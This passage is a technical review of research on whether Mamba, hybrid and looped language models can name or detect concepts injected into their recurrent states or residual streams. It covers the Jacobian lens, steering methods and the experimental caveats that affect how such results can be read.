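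Additional layers can slow the loss of earlier information from a recurrent model's state. When a layer reads old information from its state, the result enters the residual stream at the current token, and the layers above can store it again. Wang and colleagues found that deeper state-space models made better use of long texts until the gains levelled off, which they attribute to the vectors for different tokens becoming too similar. Wang and Reid could still recover some earlier words from Mamba's state late in an 80-word list.

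### Which layers can read the trace

Memory across tokens differs from feedback from late layers to early ones, though the two are easy to confuse. Attention at layer 20 reads keys and values that the model computed from earlier tokens' residual streams at that layer, before later layers added to them. A state-space layer at the same depth builds its state from the same kind of input. In both designs, a layer's memory feeds that layer and the ones above it. Injecting a vector between layers 37 and 38 therefore does not change what layers 1 to 37 compute at that token or any later one, as long as the text stays the same.

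Generated text is the exception, because each new token enters at the bottom of the network. But a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than a vector of several thousand numbers can. A report that relies on generated text also fails Lindsey's internality criterion, because the information passes through the model's own output.

Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, built a model without this restriction. Their Feedback Transformer combines the outputs of all layers at each token into one memory vector, which every layer can read at later tokens. They trained it to follow short programs that repeatedly changed three variables. It reached 99.1% accuracy, compared with 33.7% for a comparable ordinary transformer. Each time a variable changes, an ordinary transformer can find the new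 value only one layer higher up, so it eventually runs out of layers. The feedback slows training because the model has to process tokens one after another.

Looping also sends results from late layers to early ones, but within a single token. Ouro passes the output of its 48th layer back to its first, so the early layers in the second loop work on what the late layers produced in the first loop. Huginn loops only its middle layers, so its first two layers never receive results from later ones.

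This feedback has limits. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, treat Ouro's four loops as one stack of 192 layers in which the same weights recur. Information still only moves forward in this stack, and no later loop can use what forms late in the last one. Ouro's training also makes the state at the end of every loop readable as a word prediction, and Wang and Reid found that the next loop rebuilds its concepts from that state. An injected vector may therefore reach the next loop only in a changed form, if at all.

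### Why looping might help

A model can contain information that it does not report. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, for example, much of the signal for "yes" never reached the output. A looped model could send such a signal through its early and middle layers again, and those layers might then turn it into an answer.

*Loop as a Bridge* (Chen, Liu and Shao, 2026) starts from this hypothesis. It compares a model's stated verdict on whether an answer is correct with the verdict of a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. The best possible probe must be at least as accurate as the best possible stated verdict, because the model computes its verdict from its final activations and a probe could copy that computation. In practice, probes are often more accurate. Chen and colleagues expected extra loops to close the gap by letting the model monitor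 its own representations.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) defines true introspection as a model simulating itself, including its own self-modelling, to any depth. A single forward pass of a transformer cannot do this because it can only solve problems in TC⁰, which are those that circuits of fixed depth can solve however long the input is. Writing out reasoning adds steps, but these steps work on text. Recurrence in the hidden state might ease the limit, although the paper argues that it still would not let a model simulate its own weights.

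This second argument greatly overstates how much computation accurate introspection needs. Reporting one injected concept takes a fixed amount of computation, and ordinary transformers sometimes do it in one pass. The argument also doesn't favour Mamba, which Merrill and colleagues note has the same TC⁰ limit, or a looped model with a fixed number of loops, which still has fixed depth. The case for looping rests on the more modest idea that a second pass can use a signal that the first pass did not.

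### Why compression might hurt

A transformer can select which earlier tokens to attend to after it receives a question, whereas a recurrent model has to select what information to keep as it reads, before the question arrives. The recurrent model is likely to lose information about an injected state, because ordinary training doesn't reward it for remembering that its activations at an earlier token were unusual.

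The size of the state is not the main obstacle in a short test. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) shows that one head of linear attention, a simplified form of attention that works as a recurrent layer, has a state of d² + d numbers, where d is the head's dimension. With d = 128, that is 16,512 numbers at any text length. A standard attention head of the same dimension stores 256 numbers per token, so its cache is larger only after about 65 tokens. Saying which of ten tokens was altered, if any, takes only about 3.5 bits, so a recurrent model has room for the answer, provided it has learned to record it.

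A recurrent network's state runs out of space over longer texts with many details. Fan and colleagues also tested an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, on their programs. With three variables it scored 82.8%, far above the ordinary transformer, because it could update its state at every step. With five variables it scored only 32.1%, which they attribute to having to store all the values in a single vector.

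Hybrids should avoid most of this problem, since their attention layers keep a cache. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied how hybrids divide work between recurrent and attention layers. They gave the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B a list of eight word pairs and asked for the partner of one word. The answer first became available at layer 19, an attention layer. The three recurrent layers just before it determined which word's partner it retrieved. When Zeng and colleagues replaced these recurrent layers' output at the last token with their output from a prompt about a different word, the model gave that other word's partner in 99% of cases.

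If self-reports work the same way, a hybrid's attention layers would find the altered token, using information from its recurrent layers about what to look for. But an attention layer can store a trace of the injection only if it comes after the injection site. In the Granite hybrids that Zeng and colleagues tested, only four of the 40 layers are attention layers. An injection at a late layer might have only one attention layer after it, or none, and the hybrid would then have to rely on its recurrent states, as a pure Mamba model does.

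### Why architecture might hardly matter

The main evidence that recurrence would matter little is the detection circuit that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes in Gemma, which works mainly through MLPs and does not depend on any one attention layer. If attention contributes so little, replacing it with a recurrent layer should not change much. Hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Granite keep their MLPs, but pure Mamba models have gated connections around the state-space step instead, so they would need to learn an equivalent circuit in different parts.

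Training makes a large difference. OLMo gained the ability to detect injections through DPO, with no change in architecture. Developers can apply DPO to any language model, because it needs only the probabilities the model assigns to replies. If an untuned Mamba fails the test, it may be failing for the same reason as an untuned transformer.

This evidence mostly concerns immediate reports, because the steering in Gemma continued through the answer. Qwen still detected the steering when Lederman and Mahowald stopped it at the end of the question, but the model began its answer only a few tokens later. A recurrent state that retained 90% of a trace at each token would still hold 59% of it after five tokens. There is also some evidence that self-reports do not all use the same mechanism. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Lindsey found that injection had its strongest effect at an earlier layer when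 the model judged whether an earlier word was intentional, which requires information about the past, than when it detected an injected thought.

### What hybrids can compute that transformers cannot

Recurrent layers also have a theoretical advantage in tasks where the order of many small changes matters, such as tracking five objects through a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues explain that no fixed-depth transformer can do this for sequences of every length, assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, a class whose circuits can deepen slowly as the input gets longer. Most theorists believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

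Gated DeltaNet can follow the swaps because of the factor 2 in its update, `I − 2β_t k_t k_tᵀ`. When `β_t` is close to 1 and `k_t` is (1, −1)/√2, this matrix swaps two entries of the state. Without the factor 2, it would replace both entries with their average, and the state would no longer show which was which.

Merrill and colleagues then combine swapping with recall. The model receives a long string of bits, five pointers to positions in the string, and a series of swaps between the pointers. It must output the bit that the first pointer indicates after the last swap. A hybrid can track the swaps with its recurrent layers and then fetch the bit with attention. A transformer cannot track the swaps, again assuming that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, and a recurrent network cannot store a string of unlimited length. A second theorem shows that hybrids can solve every problem in NC¹ if the input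 is padded with enough blank tokens, whereas transformers with the same padding remain limited to TC⁰. In tests of small trained models, the hybrid stayed accurate as the pointer task got longer, while the transformer and the recurrent network got worse.

These theorems have little direct bearing on self-report. Detecting and naming an injected concept does not involve a long series of ordered changes, and the limits apply to inputs of unlimited length. The results also do not cover every hybrid, since Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear leave out the factor 2.

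Recurrence could matter for questions about a changing state, such as which of five options a model favoured after a long series of revisions. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) likewise hypothesizes that recurrent layers help with predictions that depend on a changing state, and that hybrids do best where a text requires both state tracking and recall. Recurrence might also affect self-prediction, because a model that can follow a program may be better at predicting its own answers about that program. But that would show a difference in general ability, which an experimenter would have to separate from any difference in self-knowledge.

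### Predictions for the three kinds of report

| Position | Immediate report | Delayed report | Report about an earlier position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looping helps | Looped transformers do better, especially when several loops follow the injection; Mamba gains nothing | Looped transformers keep their advantage, because later loops cache a more fully processed state | Little further gain, because the model still finds the position through attention |
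| Compression hurts | No difference | Mamba gets worse as more text intervenes; hybrids much less so | Mamba does worst, and worse still with more candidate positions; hybrids stay close to transformers |
| Architecture hardly matters | No difference after the same post-training | No difference as long as the trace survives | No difference if training teaches the model to record positions |

An immediate test cannot separate the second position from the third, since both predict no difference. Telling them apart requires varying the amount of text between the injection and the question, which researchers have done little of so far, even with transformers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), which covers eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, mainly tested immediate reports and lists delayed ones among its gaps.

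The third view is weakest for reports about an earlier position in the text, because Zou and colleagues found attention heads that locate the relevant position. A recurrent model would need another way to locate it. Stating the question before the injection should help a recurrent model more than a transformer if the recurrent model's difficulty is choosing what to store.

A delayed test also needs a control for ordinary memory. The experimenter can place a visible word where the injection would have been and ask for it after the same delay. If Mamba fails to recall the word as often as it misses the injection, its low score on the injection test reflects poor memory in general and is not evidence about introspection specifically.

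## Can Mamba and hybrid models name concepts injected into them?

Some Mamba and hybrid models can name an injected concept if the experimenter injects it into the recurrent state and also supplies the "yes" in their answer. In a September 2026 study, Wang and Reid found that a Mamba-3 model named about half of the words they injected into its state and a hybrid named nearly all of them, while two older Mamba models named almost none. When they injected the words into the residual stream, the usual injection site in transformers, no model of any design named more than 6%.

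*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) points out that interpretability research has mostly concerned transformers. There was little earlier work to build on, but the test was possible because researchers had already steered recurrent models through their states and could use the Jacobian lens to find the direction in a model's activations that leads towards a given word.

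### Steering a recurrent model through its state

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested whether steering vectors work in Mamba and RWKV. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer displayed a behaviour, such as a wish to survive, and the other did not. Their steering vector for the residual stream was the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of answer, and they computed one for the recurrent state in the same way.

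Paulo and colleagues' closest comparison was between a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and BTLM-3B, a transformer. Both models were pretrained on SlimPajama, and the team fine-tuned both for chat. Steering the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. For some behaviours, such as sycophancy, steering had very little effect on either model.

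Steering the state also worked in both Mamba and RWKV. Steering the state and the residual stream together had only a slightly larger effect than steering one of them, and the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because a vector added to the residual stream already changes the state.

They also showed how long a change to the state can last. They asked RWKV for a story about dogs and, at the last token before its reply, added a vector to its state once. They had made the vector from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English". RWKV wrote the story in French. Steering a residual stream usually means adding the vector at every token. Paulo and colleagues did not ask the models whether they noticed anything, so their results show control of the output, not introspection.

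### How the Jacobian lens finds a word's direction

Lindsey computes steering vectors from activations recorded while a model reads about a concept. Wang and Reid calculate theirs from derivatives, using the Jacobian lens that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026).

The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer would change the residual stream after the last layer. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect for one text. Since the effect differs between texts, the lens averages it:

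```
J = average of ∂Z/∂h
```

Here `h` is the residual stream at the chosen layer and token, and `Z` is the sum of the final residual streams at that token and the ones after it. Wang and Reid averaged over 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens.

Researchers can use the matrix to read a layer or write to it. To read, they multiply `h` by `J` and convert the result into word scores, as the model does after its last layer. The logit lens skips the multiplication. To write, they use the transpose of `J`. If `u` is the vector the model uses to score "lightning", then `Jᵀu` is the direction at the chosen layer that, on average, most increases that score.

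Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to argue that the middle layers of a transformer hold a shared set of concepts that the model can both put into words and use in further reasoning. They compare this to global workspace theory, in which information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. However, in their study of looped transformers, Wang and Reid explain that the lens cannot show a concept the model is holding but not currently using to predict the text, because that concept contributes nothing to the derivatives.

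In a Mamba model, the recurrent state might hold such concepts too. To build a lens for it, Wang and Reid treat all the numbers in a layer's state as one long vector. The state at token t affects the final output both through what the layer reads from it immediately and through what the layer carries over to the next token:

```
g_t = r_t + g_(t+1) A_(t+1)
```

`r_t` is the immediate effect, `A_(t+1)` determines how much of the state the layer retains, and `g_t` is the total effect. Averaging `g_t` gives a full-path lens, and averaging `r_t` gives a readout-only lens. Suppose two entries in the state have the same immediate effect at every token, but the layer retains 50% of the first and 90% of the second from one token to the next. Over a long text, their total effects approach 2 and 10 times the immediate effect. The full-path lens therefore gives the second entry five times as much weight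 as the first, while the readout-only lens weights them equally.

Wang and Reid first used the lenses only for reading. One prompt asked what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. In Mamba-2, the state lens at block 28, one of the model's layers, ranked "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 at every block over the words "its northern border", then returned. Conversely, in a question about the emerald birthstone, "May" appeared in the residual stream near the end but never reached the state lens's top 100.

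Across six kinds of task, the best state lens recovered unstated concepts better than the residual lens on five for Mamba-1, all six for Mamba-2, and five for one version of Mamba-3 and four for the other. But a model does not necessarily depend on everything a lens can read. When Wang and Reid removed up to ten readable directions from the state in each of Mamba-2's 33 middle blocks, the model still gave all 37 answers it had originally got right. Removing directions from the residual stream in the same way left only 22 of the 37 answers correct.

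### Residual injection and state injection

A vector added to the residual stream at one token is present only at that token, but a vector injected into a recurrent layer's state carries over to later tokens. If the layer retains 99% of its state at each token, 86% of the vector remains after 15 tokens.

Mamba-3 also rotates parts of its state as it processes tokens, so an injected vector rotates as well as shrinks. Wang and Reid calculate Mamba-3's lens in coordinates that rotate with the state.

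Repeated injections into the state can also add up. If the experimenter adds a vector `v` at every token and the layer retains a share r of its state from one token to the next, the total approaches `v/(1 − r)`, which is 10`v` for r = 0.9 and 100`v` for r = 0.99. Injections of the same nominal strength at the two sites may therefore differ greatly in practice.

Wang and Reid injected the vector during the question and read the model's answer about 15 tokens later, so their test involves a delayed report, though the delay is short. With residual injection, the model has to store a trace of the vector before the question ends, whereas state injection puts the vector directly in the model's memory.

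### Wang and Reid's test

The study covers Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Mamba-3, with Pythia-2.8B as a transformer control. It also includes Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid from Nvidia that combines Mamba-2 layers with attention and mixture-of-experts layers. Mixture-of-experts layers use only some of their weights for each token, so Nemotron has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion at a time. A trial has four steps:

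1. The prompt tells the model that a researcher may inject the concept of a word into its activations, and asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
2. During the question, the experimenter adds the word's lens vector to blocks in the middle half of the network. Its size is eight times the average size of the activations there. For the state, the vector comes from the readout-only lens.
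3. The experimenter writes the beginning of the answer: "Yes, I detect an injected thought. The thought is about the word", followed by an opening quotation mark.
4. The trial is a success if the injected word is the model's most likely next token.

The first word was "lightning". With a state injection, it ranked first in both Mamba-3 and Nemotron, but without one it ranked 18,967th in Mamba-3 and 25,338th in Nemotron. The table gives the results for all the words. The figure for Qwen3.6-27B comes from Wang and Reid's earlier study of looped transformers.

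| Model | Parameters | Named after residual injection | Named after state injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2 of 99 | has no recurrent state |
| Mamba-1 | 2.8 billion | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 2.7 billion | 0 of 99 | 4 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 1.5 billion | 6 of 101 | 49 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 30 billion (3 billion active) | 0 of 99 | 93 of 99 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 0 of 101 | not tested |

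The clearest comparisons are within a single model. Moving the injection from the residual stream to the state raised Mamba-3's score from 6% to 49% and Nemotron's from 0% to 94%. The weights and the question stayed the same, so the injection method must have caused the increase.

The differences between models are harder to explain. Nemotron's recurrent layers are Mamba-2 layers, yet the pure Mamba-2 model named only 4 words, so something other than this type of state must account for the gap. Nemotron is much larger and was trained differently. It also has attention layers, which could cache the concept once a recurrent layer has passed it into the residual stream. Wang and Reid's data cannot separate these explanations.

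Mamba-1's score of zero is weaker evidence than Mamba-2's low score, because in this test Wang and Reid edited only 12 of the 33 state blocks in the middle of Mamba-1, but all of the middle blocks in Mamba-2 and Mamba-3.

Another experiment shows that changes to the state can affect the output in both older models. Wang and Reid asked for an example of a category, such as a country, and edited the activations to change the model's own answer from, for example, "Canada" to "Brazil". They call this "verbal report", although the question is about countries, not the model. When they edited only the state, the target word entered the five most likely next words in 290 of 446 trials for Mamba-1 and 258 of 335 for Mamba-2. Random edits of the same size never had this effect in either model.

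These results depended heavily on the formula for the edit. The successful one was Wang and Reid's own sign-guarded steering:

```
new x = x + |x·a| (b − a)
```

Here `x` is the activation, and `a` and `b` are the directions for the old word and the new one. The absolute value ensures that the edit always pushes towards the new word. An older method, coordinate exchange, swaps how much of each word the activation contains, which can push the wrong way. With that method, state edits succeeded in only 31 trials for Mamba-1 and 1 for Mamba-2. In Nemotron, state edits succeeded in 489 of 621 trials with sign-guarded steering and in none with coordinate exchange. Failure with one kind of edit is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot use its state. The same caution applies to Mamba-1's and Mamba-2's low scores in the injection test.

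### Memory for word lists

Better memory might explain why some models name more of the injected words. Wang and Reid measured memory with ten lists of 80 words, including countries, first names, surnames and cities. After each word, they counted how many of the words shown so far were among the state lens's top five predictions at any block. They did not ask the model to recall the list.

For one list, Mamba-3's counts after 20, 40, 60 and 80 words were 6, 6, 5 and 9. Over the last quarter of all ten lists, the state lens recovered an average of 7.5 words in Mamba-1, 6.7 in Mamba-2, 5.9 in Mamba-3 and 3.1 in Nemotron. The residual lens recovered an average of 2.1 in Pythia and 0.7 in Qwen3.6-27B.

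This order is the exact reverse of the one in the injection test. Mamba-1 had the most readable words and named no injected concepts, while Nemotron had the fewest and named nearly all. How much earlier text a lens can recover evidently does not determine how well a model names an injected concept.

The counts also do not show that recurrent models remember more than transformers, because a transformer keeps its record of the list in the key-value cache, which Wang and Reid did not read. Their published ranges imply that the residual stream alone held about 0.8 readable words in Mamba-1, 0.5 in Mamba-2, 1.0 in Mamba-3 and 1.6 in Nemotron, all below Pythia's 2.1. The counts depend on how many blocks the lens covers. Mamba-1's count was 0.3 when Wang and Reid read a small subset and 7.5 when they read 63. A second counting method gave about 18.7 words in Mamba-1 and 18.6 in Mamba-2.

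### Naming is not detection

As Wang and Reid acknowledge, their test measures forced identification, so it does not show whether Nemotron would have reported an injection unprompted, or how often it would have reported one on trials without an injection.

Removing the supplied "yes" probably would not have helped. All the models in the Mamba study except Qwen are base models, and the base versions of Gemma and OLMo could not distinguish injected trials from clean ones.

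Even the naming could have a simpler explanation. Lindsey's vectors make the concept word more likely as a side effect, whereas a Jacobian lens vector is defined as the direction that makes it more likely. A strong injection could put "lightning" at the top of the list even if the question about injected thoughts had no effect. An experimenter could check this by making the same injection before an unrelated sentence that also ends in an opening quotation mark, such as one about the last word on a page. If the model completed that sentence with "lightning" just as often, its answer to the original question would not be a report about its state. Wang and Reid do not report such a control for this test.

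Some of their other results are relevant to this explanation. They gave the models 90 questions that require an unstated intermediate concept, and replaced that concept with another. In a question about Einstein's first name, for example, they replaced Einstein with Newton. A model that used the new concept in its reasoning would answer "Isaac". All four recurrent models instead answered "Newton" after sign-guarded edits to both the state and the residual stream.

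When only the state was edited, Mamba-1 answered with the replacement concept itself on none of the 90 questions, Mamba-2 on 10, Mamba-3 on 14 and Nemotron on 31. The models rank in the same order on naming injected words. We would expect this match if writing to the state mainly pushes a word towards the output, but four models are too few to establish a relationship, and these edits used the full-path lens instead of the readout-only one.

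Mamba-3's results are some evidence against this simple account. After sign-guarded edits to its state, it gave the correct new answer on 16 of the 90 questions, compared with 1 without an edit. For example, when Wang and Reid replaced "elephant" with "snake" in its state during a question about noses, it answered "tongue". Mamba-3 can therefore sometimes use a concept in its state for further reasoning. When they also edited the residual stream, it gave none of the correct new answers and often gave the replacement concept instead.

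Wang and Reid also tested whether a topic becomes easier to read with the lens when the prompt tells the model to focus on it. In Qwen3.6-27B, the topic was among the lens's top five words 38% of the time with that instruction and 7% of the time in the control condition. For the recurrent states, the corresponding figures were 7% and 9% in Mamba-3, and 3% and 5% in Nemotron. Mamba-3 and Nemotron, the two models that named the most injected words, therefore showed no sign of deliberate control over the contents of their states that the lens could detect.

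### Comparing architectures at the same site

The residual stream is the only site that all the models share, and their scores there barely differ. Pythia named 2 of 99 words, and Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 named none. A gap that size would occur by chance about half the time. Mamba-3 named 6 of 101, which is also not clearly better than Pythia's score.

Nearly every model failed at this site, however, so the test cannot show whether the models differ in ability. Transformers can do much better under other conditions. Gemma3-27B reached about 58% on forced identification with Lindsey's kind of vector and an injection that continued through the answer. The low scores in Wang and Reid's test may come from its small models or from the timing or strength of the injection.

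Pythia is the best available match for Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, because all three have between 2.7 and 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and Reid report that their pure Mamba models were pretrained on the Pile, a public collection of text. Pythia was also pretrained on it. Wang and Reid warn that the models in their study use different tokenizers, but they don't specify which models differ. With that caveat, the comparison shows no clear difference, even with state injection in the Mamba models: 2 of 99 for Pythia, 0 of 99 for Mamba-1 and 4 of 99 for Mamba-2.

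The large scores come from injecting into a site that the transformer lacks. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is the key-value cache, but Wang and Reid did not inject anything into Pythia's cache or the cache of Nemotron's attention layers. Nemotron's 93 successes therefore came from vectors placed directly in its memory, whereas Pythia's 2 came from vectors that it had to store for itself. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that information reaching the answer only through the cache can also affect the reports of a transformer, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

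A Jacobian lens for the cache should be possible, because an attention head's output depends linearly on the stored values if the attention weights are fixed, just as a Mamba layer's readout depends linearly on its state. A vector added to the stored values would also last until the model answers without fading, though its effect would depend on whether the model attended to those tokens.

### Qwen3.6-27B is a hybrid

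Wang and Reid list Qwen3.6-27B under "Transformers" alongside Pythia, and their study of looped transformers uses it as the standard transformer baseline. But most of its layers are recurrent. QXA's *Qwen3.6 27B*, a copy of the model's release with its model card, gives this layout for the 64 layers:

```
16 × (3 × (Gated DeltaNet → FFN) → 1 × (Gated Attention → FFN))
```

FFN stands for feed-forward network, another name for an MLP. Each of the 16 groups has three Gated DeltaNet layers and one attention layer, so 48 of the 64 layers are recurrent and the other 16 use attention. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-27B-MTP-GGUF*, another copy of the card, gives the same layout.

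Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B*, calls the model "dense", which means only that it has no mixture-of-experts layers. It doesn't imply that every layer uses attention. The previous generation, Qwen3.5, had the same three-to-one pattern, as Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) note in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*.

When Qwen3.6-27B is counted as a hybrid, Pythia is the only transformer in the comparison. Both hybrids, Qwen and Nemotron, scored zero when concepts were injected into the residual stream. Qwen's failure therefore does not show that large transformers are unable to name injected concepts. It also does not predict how Qwen would respond to a state injection, since Nemotron named 93 of 99 words injected into its state. Qwen's result of 0.7 readable words on the list test is similarly limited, because Wang and Reid read only its residual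 stream and not the states of its 48 recurrent layers.

Extending the state lens to Qwen would require changing the calculation to track Gated DeltaNet's corrections to individual entries through every token. The recursion for `g_t` still applies, because each new state is a linear function of the old one for fixed layer inputs.

The positions of Qwen's attention layers might also affect the choice of injection layer. Su and colleagues found that a few extremely large activations build up in hybrids just before each attention layer. Deleting the four largest at each attention layer's input reduced average accuracy on their benchmarks by 22% to 64%. Injecting a concept just before an attention layer could therefore disrupt the model more than injecting it a few layers earlier.

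Qwen3.6-27B is nevertheless a good candidate for a state injection test. Unlike the other models in the table, it has been post-trained, so an experimenter could leave out the supplied "yes" and measure detection against clean trials.

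## Can looped transformers report injected concepts?

Ouro and Huginn are both looped transformers, but Ouro can sometimes name a concept that researchers inject into its residual stream, while Huginn failed the same test completely. Looping itself does not seem to explain Ouro's success. Chen and colleagues found that Ouro got better at naming concepts only when the injection was in the last loop. If extra loops let a model examine its own activations, an injected concept should be easier to report when more loops follow the injection.

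### Choosing a loop

In an ordinary transformer, an experimenter specifies an injection site by choosing a layer. In a looped transformer, each layer runs several times on the same token, so the experimenter also has to choose which loop to record the steering vector from and which loop to add it to. In Ouro-2.6B, whose 48 layers normally run four times, layer 38 runs at steps 38, 86, 134 and 182 of 192.

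Ouro uses the same weights in all four loops, but a vector recorded in one loop may have a slightly different effect in another. Wang and Reid used the Jacobian lens to estimate how a change at each layer affects the end of its own loop, then compared these estimates between loops. Estimates for the same layer in different loops had an average cosine similarity of 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs and 1 for a perfect match. The similarity between loops 3 and 4 was 0.988, so a vector from loop 3 should work well in loop 4, but one from loop 1 might not.

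Looping also complicates the code for recording and injecting activations. Researchers usually read or change activations with a small piece of code attached to a layer, and in a looped model this code runs on every loop. Wang and Reid found that a standard recorder silently keeps only the last loop's activations. Injection code written the same way would add the vector on every loop unless it counted the loops. Ouro's early-exit gate can also prevent an injection, because a token that exits after loop 3 never receives one planned for loop 4. According to Wang and Reid, about a third of tokens would exit after loop 3, so the experimenter has to fix the number of loops.

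### Detection and identification in Ouro

Chen and colleagues adapted Lindsey's protocol to Ouro in January 2026. They computed vectors for 50 concepts at a layer 80% of the way through the stack, subtracting the average activations for 100 other concepts from each concept's activations. They added a vector during a particular loop while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. They ran 64 trials for each concept, and Qwen3-235B judged the answers.

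The judge's verdicts gave two scores: the detection rate minus the false-positive rate, and how often the model named the right concept. Chen and colleagues extracted vectors at each loop from 1 to 8 and injected them at each loop from 1 to 8, which gave an 8 by 8 grid for each score.

Corrected detection tended to rise with the number of loops, and the models were more likely to detect injections close to the last loop. Identification improved only for injections in the last loop itself, even though the model had processed earlier injections for longer. Chen and colleagues had hoped for "continuous introspection", in which the model monitors its activations from loop to loop. They conclude that Ouro's awareness of an injected concept seems limited to the last loop, and warn that this may be specific to Ouro.

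The detection result is more interesting for introspection because the correction removes any general tendency to say yes, though not one that the injected vectors themselves might create. Lindsey checked for this by making the same injections before unrelated yes-or-no questions, but Chen and colleagues do not report such a check. They also describe their results as trends and do not quote rates in the text, which makes Ouro's performance hard to compare with Gemma's or Claude's.

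### Loops beyond Ouro's training

Half of the loops in this grid are beyond the four that Ouro's developers settled on. Zhu and colleagues started training with eight loops, but the loss spiked and the gradients oscillated. After 3 trillion tokens, they cut the loops to four for the remaining 4.7 trillion. Only 16 of the grid's 64 cells have both extraction and injection within the first four loops.

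The problem is greater for the 2.6-billion-parameter model. Zhu and colleagues made it at the switch by duplicating the original 24 layers, so its 48-layer stack never trained with eight loops. The 1.4-billion-parameter model kept its 24 layers and trained with eight loops, but only in the first stage.

Running a looped model for more loops than it was trained on can harm its performance. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, report that performance often peaks at a certain number of loops and then collapses. In Ouro, however, Zhu and colleagues found that answers to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond four loops. Still, a weak response to injections in loops 5 to 7 could occur because the model wasn't trained to run that long.

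It is also unclear which loop was last. Chen and colleagues ran the models with one to eight loops, but each grid shows only the extraction and injection loops, not the total number of loops. If the last loop was loop 8, their main finding comes from a part of the computation that the finished models never trained on. If it was sometimes loop 4, the finding is better supported. Repeating the experiment with exactly four loops would resolve this.

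### Naming injected concepts in Ouro and Huginn

Wang and Reid compared Ouro's 2.6-billion-parameter base model with Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B. They ran Ouro for no more than its normal four loops and Huginn for 16, about half its average in training. They injected roughly a hundred concepts one at a time, using vectors from the Jacobian lens, and asked each model to name what it was thinking of. They then measured how highly the injected word ranked among all possible next tokens.

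One of the words was "lightning". The table shows its rank as the injection gets stronger, where rank 1 is the model's most likely answer.

| Injection strength | Rank in Ouro-2.6B | Rank in Huginn | Rank in Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7,524 | 15,969 | 10,533 |
| 0.5 | 1,809 | 3,755 | 1,084 |
| 1 | 622 | 3,935 | 533 |
| 2 | 114 | 3,798 | 292 |
| 4 | 31 | 3,422 | 218 |
| 8 | 8 | 3,151 | 189 |

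At the greatest injection strength, the injected word ranked first in Ouro for 31% of concepts, and its median rank was about 2. In Huginn, none of the 97 concepts reached the top 100 at any strength, though injection still improved the median rank from 40,666 to 16,258 in a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. In Qwen, the best rank for any concept was 173.

Ouro's answers clearly depended on the injected vectors, because the words ranked in the thousands without an injection. But the test has no yes-or-no question and no false-positive rate. Like forced identification, it measures whether the model can name the injected concept, so it cannot show whether Ouro would have detected anything unusual.

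Supervised fine-tuning did not change Ouro's score. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, which Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned from the base model on about 8.3 million examples, also scored 31%. That fits the results from OLMo, which began to detect injections only with DPO, a stage the Thinking model did not have. Zhu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, but it did not significantly improve performance.

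The models ranked differently when Wang and Reid replaced a concept that was already present, the one behind the answer a model was about to give. The new word entered Huginn's top five in 124 of 126 trials (98%), compared with 106 of 133 in Ouro (80%) and 69% in Qwen. Huginn can therefore put the contents of its residual stream into words very reliably under some conditions.

Wang and Reid take this as evidence that voicing existing content and voicing new content are separate abilities. But they also intervened at different tokens in the two experiments. They made the swap at every token, including the last one, from which the model produces its answer. They injected new concepts only at the tokens of the user's instruction, so attention had to carry the concept to the last token before it could affect the answer. This difference could partly explain the gap between Huginn's 98% and its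 zero.

An experimenter could check this by restricting the swap to the instruction tokens and seeing whether Huginn's score falls. Injecting the new concepts at every token would be less informative, since Huginn might well produce the word, but possibly only because the vector put it directly into the answer.

Qwen's failure is also hard to interpret. Wang and Reid treat it as a sign that size cannot make up for the kind of training Ouro received, but they used only one style of question. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that another Qwen model gave almost no sign of detecting injections until they changed the prompt. Qwen3.6-27B is also a hybrid, so the comparison includes no ordinary transformer. It can show a difference between two looped models, but not whether looping helps or hurts.

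### What passes from one loop to the next

Ouro and Huginn handle the boundary between loops in nearly opposite ways, which affects what an injection can do. In Ouro, the state at the end of each loop is close to a finished prediction. Wang and Reid converted these states directly into word probabilities and found that they already assigned the model's actual next token a probability of 0.61 to 0.65 on average. The next loop then rebuilds the concepts from this word-like state.

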